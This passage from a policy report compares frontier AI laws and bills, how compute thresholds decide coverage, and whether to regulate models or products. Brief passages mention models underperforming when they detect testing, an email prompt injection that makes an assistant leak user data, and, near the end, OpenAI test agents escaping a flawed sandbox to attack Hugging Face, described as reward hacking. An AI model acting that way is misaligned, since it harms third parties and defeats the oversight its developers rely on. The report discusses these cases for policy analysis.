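- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand.

The bill defines systemic risk more loosely than the EU does. Its definition covers significant harmful effects on individual and social rights and sets no compute threshold. Regulators could more easily cover a small but dangerous model, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they were covered. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil. Regulators could also suspend a system's development, supply or operation.

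Brazil's Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on the bill in 2025. The committee reports before the full Chamber votes, and if the deputies change the bill, it goes back to the Senate. The disputed parts include rules on paying authors and artists for training data, so Brazil, like Britain, has tied AI safety to copyright. Brazilians elected a new Congress in October 2026, but under the Chamber's rules a bill that came from the Senate does not expire when the term ends, so this one can remain pending much longer than the FRONTIER Act.

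### Canada and Australia drop their plans

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, as part of a larger privacy bill. The original text covered "high-impact systems" but left ministers to define them later, which critics said gave Parliament very little to judge. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that added general-purpose systems. Developers of general-purpose systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, test their safeguards and publish a plain description of what the system could do. Companies that committed the most serious offences could have been fined up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

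The bill lapsed in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. The next government could have reintroduced it but chose not to. Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and that he would not simply revive the old bill. That left advanced models with a voluntary code from September 2023 and an AI safety institute that does research and has no enforcement powers.

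Australia got as far as a detailed proposal. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a paper with ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and an assessment of whether the developer had complied. The government proposed to apply them to every general-purpose model, reasoning that nobody can foresee all the ways people will use one. The guardrails would have covered many more developers than SB 53 or the higher tier of the EU's AI Act, including some whose models were years behind the frontier.

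The plan's breadth made it easy to attack as a burden on the whole industry. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The government went further in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, which set the guardrails aside and relied on existing laws and regulators, along with a new AI Safety Institute with 29.9 million Australian dollars of funding.

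Existing laws can deal with many harms from AI products, such as misleading claims, discrimination and privacy breaches, but they do much less to prevent a catastrophe. Australia could have passed a narrower law covering only the largest developers, which would have addressed much of the complaint about costs.

### Japan and India

Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025 that contains no penalties. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give advice. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law at that stage and could use existing ones. In March 2024, India's technology ministry had told large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to the public. It dropped the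 permission requirement two weeks later, after startups and investors protested.

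## How should a law decide which models or developers it covers?

Most laws and bills on frontier AI cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while South Korea and the American states set it ten times higher, at 10^26. Training compute works well as a first filter because a company can estimate it before training starts and only rich companies can afford so much of it. But it is a poor measure of danger, and a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models each year as developers learn to do more with the same compute. California, New York and Illinois also consider a company's revenue, but only to exempt developers from duties, so high revenue cannot bring in a company whose models fall below the compute threshold.

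### The tests in each law and bill

A model can enter the EU's higher tier through the compute presumption in the European Commission's *Article 51* or through designation by the Commission. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's number of parameters (its weights), training data, compute, benchmark results, how autonomously it can act, and how many people and businesses use it.

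Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions in the three American states "materially identical". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the test in the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the figure in the House version of the Sanders-Casar bill.

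| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, higher tier | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption. The Commission can also designate a model under Annex XIII. | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for the full duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | The same |
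| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, cutting-edge technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on basic rights | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion ("large"), or above $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | A very large model | More than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
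| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | At least 10^25 for the pause on development | None |

The U.S. House of Representatives version of the FRONTIER Act misprints its key threshold as "10✖26". Read as multiplication, that is 260 operations, a threshold low enough to cover almost any foundation model. Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure as 10^26.

The states' company tests count all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, while Anthropic's counts only revenue from AI. Under the states' tests, a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large developer because of its grocery sales. The June draft of the federal bill used the states' figure of $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill replaced it with tests of revenue and AI spending, and a developer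 has to meet both.

The EU also sets a compute threshold for its lower tier, which covers general-purpose models of any strength. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that the smallest models in its sample came from academics and non-profits doing research, whom the Act was not meant to burden. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a program that transcribes speech stays outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

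### How to estimate training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

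6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model would be well above the EU's threshold but at only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, its developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens. The example is realistic, since Meta published very similar figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024.

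A company can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. A developer running 16,000 of them at half that speed would reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 53 days.

The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin is so wide that a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, above it.

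The short formula doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The Commission recommends it only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, a developer counts the operations performed in training, so P is in effect the number of active parameters.

Whether a calculation counts all of a model's parameters or only the active ones can decide whether a law applies. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, while counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The first figure is correct, so the EU's presumption did not cover DeepSeek-V3, even though it competed with the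 leading American models of its day.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and distillation

Developers usually keep training a model after the first long run, and the EU, California, New York and Illinois all add this later compute to the total. The three states count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) and other material modifications. The European Commission treats all of a company's later work on a model as part of the same model. A model that starts below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can therefore pass it months after release, so its developer has to keep tracking compute.

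The Commission's guidelines also cover "synthetic" data, which a company generates with an AI model and then uses for training. The developer must count the compute used to generate this data, including any data it discarded, unless the data is public. For example, if a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer can leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. Leaving out safety tests is sensible, because otherwise a company just below the compute threshold would have a reason to test less.

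A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its legal provider in the EU only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Hardly any company would use that much compute to adapt a model. The rule protects small businesses, but it doesn't cover somebody who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, because that takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute.

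The American position is less clear. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes an opponent of the bill, Kudon, as saying that smaller companies that build on large or open-source models "typically fall into that definition". That is probably wrong in California and New York, where a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. A firm that spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning hasn't done that. The Illinois bill's definition omits that wording and counts the original training run together with later changes, so it is more open to Kudon's reading. Even if covered, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties.

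Distillation creates a bigger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", and the student picks up much of the parent's ability. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes two trillion tokens of private training data for a 30-billion-parameter student. Writing the data takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 3.6 × 10^23, a total of about 2 × 10^24. The student is far below the EU's threshold, even though its parent was well above it.

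New York's law originally counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The bill text from the New York State Senate defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The state removed this rule when it amended the law in 2026, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Dropping the cost requirement was sensible, because chip prices change and companies rarely publish what they pay. Dropping the distillation rule made New York's law match California's, but it left both states without a rule that covers distilled models.

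### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They argue that compute is the best single measure available for deciding which models to examine more closely. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A company also has to reserve its chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before it knows what the model can do. The EU relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission early.

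A compute threshold also spares small firms. At the speed assumed above, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 56 million chip-hours, which costs more than $110 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A start-up or university that cannot spend close to that much can tell without hiring a lawyer that the law doesn't apply to it.

According to AGORA, California's legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to favour definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can check. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but it is harder for outsiders to check because companies rarely publish their figures. A government could check them if it had the power to demand records from cloud providers and data centres.

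Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select models for further examination, and would choose each model's safeguards based on evidence about that model. On this view, a threshold that covers some harmless models does little damage as long as the initial requirements are light. This argument applies much better to SB 53's transparency reports than to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop all work on a model because its developer had used 10^25 FLOP.

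### What efficiency does to a fixed line

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold gain each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP:

| Time | Compute needed for the same ability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
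|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10^26 | At the line | Yes |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Barely |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

If the compute needed to build an equally dangerous model falls threefold each year, then after two years a new developer could build one with a ninth of the compute and have no obligations under the American laws. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP was already old when the states adopted it, because it comes from President Biden's order of October 2023. If the threefold rate has held since then, the capabilities lawmakers expected from 10^26 FLOP in 2023 now take less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

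A law meant to catch a fixed level of danger should therefore lower its compute threshold over time, while a law meant to follow the frontier should raise it, because the leading companies keep using more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has estimated that the compute behind frontier models grew four to five times a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier at 10^26 operations would have to rise to about 2 × 10^27 in two years. Legislators have to choose between these aims, and most of the laws are unclear about which one they serve.

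There is a good argument for a threshold that follows the frontier. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown point out that efficiency gains also help the largest developers, who will usually discover new dangerous abilities first. Governments can learn about a danger from those companies and build defences, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, before other developers catch up. If governments don't use that time, the threshold only delays the problem by a year or two.

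### Reasoning at run time and the weak link to risk

Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model after it is trained. Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models can often solve harder problems if they run for longer, without extra training. A company can also run many copies of a model together, and hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A training threshold doesn't take the number of copies into account.

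Newer models sometimes use less training compute than older ones. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into improving the model after the first training run. The EU and the states count compute used for reinforcement learning, so they include part of that effort. They don't count better methods or better data, which can matter as much.

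Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that was outperformed within a year by much smaller models, including the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training that version of Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what Falcon took. The example is sound, although Cohere sells fairly small models and would gain from rules that ignored size.

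Her criticism is strongest for specialised models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025 to predict and design DNA sequences, was trained with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below every threshold for frontier models, and Evo 2 does not generate human language, so the EU's indicative test for general-purpose models does not cover it either. Its developers excluded viruses that infect people and other complex organisms from the training data, but no frontier law required them to. Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, but none of the states copied it.

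Hooker's evidence shows that a model below a compute threshold can be dangerous and that one above it can be harmless. Compute can still be a useful measure, because at any one time the most capable general models tend to come from the developers with the most chips. Hooker accepts that governments may want thresholds, and suggests adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

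### How many models will cross each line

"Only a handful" of models had passed the American threshold of 10^26 by July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. JD Supra reports a projection of around 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, projects 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.

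The EU's higher tier will grow sooner. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. For the lower tier, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and perhaps 126 more.

These forecasts depend on continued spending on chips, and companies' secrecy makes even the present numbers uncertain. They also count models, but most of the duties fall on developers. Two hundred models could come from 20 companies, each with a new version every few months. The growth would create more work for the Commission than for California, because the Commission has to read a separate report on each model and the states exempt companies with lower revenue from the heaviest duties.

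Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, so a small agency could keep up. But a developer could stop being covered because a rival had trained a larger model, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether they were covered, because that would depend on how much compute their rivals had used.

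### Testing what a model can do

A law could cover a model according to its abilities, such as whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. This criterion is closest to what legislators care about, and it would cover models that became capable through efficient design, distillation or reasoning at run time. But developers can't test a model's abilities before training it, so they would learn only afterwards that the law applied. The law could then do little about the theft of a half-trained model or early use inside the company.

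Every developer would also have to test its models to learn whether the law covered them, including the small firms that a compute threshold would exempt. The result would depend on how hard the testers tried, and a model might perform worse when it can tell it is being tested. The Sanders-Casar bill shows how hard it is to draft such a definition. According to The Standard, part of its definition of superintelligence is an AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, and it is hard to see how a developer could safely test for that.

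The EU uses capabilities as a check on the compute presumption. A developer whose model uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, using benchmark results or, before training ends, forecasts of them. The European Commission says this standard will move as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2025 could leave the tier later. The developer must follow the rules until the Commission accepts its argument. It can't base that argument on its safeguards, because the Commission considers a dangerous model dangerous even if it has good safeguards.

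### Letting a regulator choose

Designation can bring in models that a numerical threshold misses. Under Annex XIII, the Commission could put a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the higher tier despite its low compute. Kim Sung-won's bill in South Korea would create a similar power.

The regulator has to find out about a model before it can designate it, and it may not find out until after release. When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, the duties begin only when it notifies the developer. If the developer has already published the weights, the duties come too late to prevent copying. Annex XIII may also lead officials to focus on popular models instead of dangerous ones, because it presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

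A regulator with broad discretion to designate models or developers could favour friendly companies or punish critics. Written criteria and a right of appeal reduce this danger but make designation slower. Designation is therefore better as an addition to a compute threshold than as a replacement for one.

### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, policy researcher Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose instead that a law cover companies based on features of the company itself, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that laws aimed at individual models are a poor fit for many of the risks, because those risks come from how a developer works as a whole, including how it protects its secrets, uses its models internally and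 treats employees who raise concerns.

Their spending test would also still work if the technology changed. A company couldn't avoid it by distilling a model, splitting the work between several models or moving compute from training models to running them, because all of these cost money. Spending is harder to hide than compute, since auditors already check large companies' accounts.

SB 53 and the laws based on it look like a compromise between the two approaches, but they don't gain this advantage. A company must first train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and only then does its revenue matter. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act have the same structure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let the company test bring developers in by itself. The difference becomes clear with four imaginary companies:

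| Company | EU, higher tier | Full duties in the three states | A spending test of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up that spends $2 billion a year, trains a 2 × 10^26 model and sells nothing yet | Probably not until release | No, because it has no revenue | Yes |
| A software company with $20 billion in revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and releases a 3.6 × 10^25 model | Yes | No, because it used too little compute | Yes |
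| A small laboratory that spends $200 million a year and releases an efficient model of 3 × 10^24 | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| A maker of self-driving cars that spends $3 billion a year on AI | No | No | Yes, unless the law excludes it |

The state laws have a serious gap, because a start-up with little or no revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a safety framework. Investors have given billions of dollars to such companies. The FRONTIER Act would leave the same gap, because it counts developers as "large" only if they have more than $50 million in revenue as well as high spending. Anthropic's framework is better here, since either revenue or research spending is enough for a developer to be covered.

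Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would miss small laboratories, which is its main weakness. If efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, companies that spend far less than $1 billion will be able to afford to build dangerous models, and a compute threshold would miss them too. Legislators also have to define AI research carefully, or the law will cover car makers whose systems cannot generate text. A spending test is still a good way to decide which companies should have safety frameworks, whistleblower rules and security plans, because these duties concern how a company is run, but it is a poor way to decide which models need testing.

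A law could combine these approaches by covering any developer that spends enough on AI research or trains a model above a compute threshold, and by letting a regulator add other models. The EU comes closest because it has a compute threshold and can designate other models, but it has no test based on the company itself. The American states have no power to designate models.

### Who can change the figures

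Any numerical threshold will go out of date, so the procedure for updating it matters almost as much as the threshold itself. In the EU, the Commission can use a delegated act to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, add benchmarks, or rewrite the criteria in Annex XIII. A delegated act is a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. South Korea's government set its compute threshold by decree and can change it without a new vote in the National Assembly.

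The three American states left the decision to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations by 1 January 2027, and must follow any federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) schedules the first recommended updates from the state's new AI office for 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly set 2029 for its agency's first recommendations. By then the figure in the Illinois law will be more than five years old, counting from Biden's order.

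New York's office probably can't lower the threshold by regulation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that under federal law, a regulation can clarify a statute's definition but generally can't override it. The office might be able to decide how developers should count synthetic data. The institute also describes a compromise in which the legislature writes a broad definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date.

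Members of Congress disagree about how much power an agency should have to change which models a law covers. The Sanders-Casar bill would let the secretary of a new AI department adjust the threshold every year. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That prevents an agency from widening its own powers, but a new definition could wait years for a vote in both chambers.

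The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising the thresholds would keep the number of covered companies small as the industry grows. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not bring its developer under the act. Congress could fix this by changing "increase" to "adjust".

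## Should the rules apply to general-purpose models or to particular products?

The European Commission drafted the EU's AI Act in 2021 around particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, negotiators had to decide how to treat models with no particular use. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules on foundation models out of the Act, so that it would regulate only uses. They failed, but California's governor made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and opponents of frontier AI laws still make it.

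### The clash over the AI Act

In a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments argued that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks come from how people apply a model. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

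The mandatory part was limited to a model card, in which each developer would have to describe what its model could and could not do, with details such as the number of parameters, intended uses and red-teaming results. A new AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem.

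The governments also rejected a separate tier for the most powerful models, which negotiators had already agreed on, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Parliament wanted the final text to include rules on foundation models. "This is a declaration of war," a European Parliament official told Euractiv (2023). Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that a compromise seemed to be getting further away. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy", according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). A group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act that didn't cover foundation models would be a historic failure.

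Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that developed foundation models, had lobbied for lighter rules. They stood to gain from them, but that does not make the argument wrong. The bigger problem is that the paper partly contradicts itself. It proposed codes of conduct to secure foundation models against abuse, which makes little sense if all the risk lies in the applications.

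Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. Parliament won on the main points, since the Act has binding rules for models and a separate tier for the most capable. But the Act also resembles the three governments' paper in some ways. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork, and the Commission could not fine anyone until a year after the duties began. President Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented. All 27 member states approved the text in February 2024.

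### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

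Newsom's objections to SB 1047 support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, legislators should extend the rules to more models, perhaps by testing what models can do to decide which ones to cover. If the danger depends on where people use a system, legislators should write rules for those uses instead. When Newsom objected that the bill covered even basic functions, he overlooked its purpose. It would have required developers to guard against mass casualties and enormous damage, and a model used mostly to suggest recipes could still help someone cause them.

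In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a reply to the governor, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the bill's required safeguards were mostly to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes much of the bill fairly but understates its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* separates the genuine disagreement over whether to regulate models or their uses from false claims by opponents, including some about the bill's "kill switch".

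Newsom did not say that California should regulate only products. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by compute, regardless of how people use them. His main objection to SB 1047 may therefore have been how much it required of developers.

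### The case for regulating products

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team and now invests in AI start-ups, compares a model to an electric motor. He points out that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a dangerous medical device or a laboratory making a bioweapon. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. He thinks they should treat AI the same way.

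Regulating particular products has a practical advantage, because a product has a purpose and a regulator can check whether the product achieves it. A medical regulator can test whether a diagnostic program misses more tumours than doctors do. Nobody can list everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do, so nobody can test all of it. Medicine, lending and cars also already have regulators, with legal powers and staff who understand the harms in their field. A new AI regulator would have to learn a little about all of these fields.

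Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024. They argue that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the difference lies in a context that it doesn't see:

- A phishing email reads like an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, and the model that writes the email never sees it.
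- Someone who wants to make a bioweapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology. A model could be sure of not helping only if it refused all bioengineering questions.
- Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

They conclude that most defences against misuse should be placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would still test models, but mainly to warn defenders of what attackers will soon be able to do.

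Ng also worries that model rules would burden developers who share their work freely. In *Time* he wrote that no technology provider can guarantee that nobody will ever misuse its technology. *Blenders Versus Bombs* argues that SB 1047 demanded something practically impossible and would have stifled open-source developers in particular. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights.

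The case for product rules also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Ng's Senate statement gives a hypothetical estimate of the chance that AI takes over and wipes out humanity within 100 years. He puts the chance that a leading system goes rogue with that goal at 0.1%, the chance that other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at 1%, and the chance that it gains the means to do it at 1%. The product is 1 in 10 million. If that is roughly right, and other catastrophes are similarly unlikely, a special law for frontier models is probably not worth much effort.

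The motor comparison is weaker than it looks, because a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, whereas a model with access to a computer can act by itself. Governments also regulate some dangerous general-purpose materials directly. For example, the EU restricts the sale of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, to the public because people can also make bombs with it.

### The case for regulating models

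*Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, accepts that sector rules are useful but expects them to miss some of the most severe risks. Hospitals and power companies are easy to identify and regulate. Criminals and hostile governments are not, and they can use the same model. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for starting with the developer:

1. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Nobody can test every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step or connecting it to other software.
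2. Safeguards can fail. Someone can hide instructions in an email, for instance, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the user's private data to a stranger.
3. Models spread quickly. In 2023 people posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its announcement, although Meta had given them only to approved researchers.

A flaw in the model also spreads to the products built on it. If 1,000 companies use a model that obeys hidden instructions, each can try to filter what goes in and comes out, but if the model is closed, only its developer can retrain it. Having one developer look for the flaw takes less work than having 1,000 customers look for it separately. The developer also knows more than most of its customers about how the model was trained.

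Regulators can also act sooner. A thief can steal a model's weights before the developer has sold anything, and a company can use a model for months before releasing it. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticized many proposed policies for failing to confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

Rules for models have a serious weakness, because the same ability is often both dangerous and useful. A model that finds security flaws helps the people who fix them as much as those who exploit them, and testing the model alone won't show who will use it. Some of the support for these rules may also be self-interested. Ng accuses large companies of exaggerating the dangers to "pull up the ladder" on new competitors, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But the three state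 laws place their heaviest duties on companies of that size and largely spare small ones, which does little to keep out competitors.

The best-known paper on each side allows for more than one kind of rule. Anderljung and colleagues call frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies, and think that more targeted rules may suit narrow models, such as one designed to find toxic chemicals. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for outputs that are harmful whatever the context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, rightly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

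### Harm without a product

In his Senate statement, Ng describes software that a company is still testing in its data centre, and has not yet offered to users, as "essentially a piece of math". He thinks it becomes an application, and therefore something to regulate, only when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose. OpenAI's agents were still being tested internally when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They harmed another company even though nobody had bought or sold the unreleased model involved.

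Toner (2026) argues in *Helen Toner* that the attack exposed a gap in policies that focus on release. Toner, who directs the research centre CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, compares AI companies to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that handle toxic chemicals, where governments oversee what happens inside as well as what comes out. She suggests running today's pre-release tests on a company's best internal model about every three months.

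The incident also supports part of the case for product rules. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), one of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to the public. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, set the agents a hacking task and relied on a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more dangerous in that setting than in a customer's browser, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Anthropic's breaches also resulted from incorrectly configured tests.

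An article on Lawfare questions OpenAI's account. The company described models so capable that they broke out, rather than negligence or a badly configured sandbox, and in the article's view that description doubles as an advertisement. If poor laboratory security was the main cause, the remedy is better laboratory security. But a law requiring that would still apply to the developer before any product exists, so product rules alone would not be enough.

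Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which came before the attack on Hugging Face, was mainly about people who misuse models. They thought their claim applied less strongly to accidents and to "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The attack was an accident of that kind, and no email scanner or medical regulator was in a position to stop OpenAI's agents.

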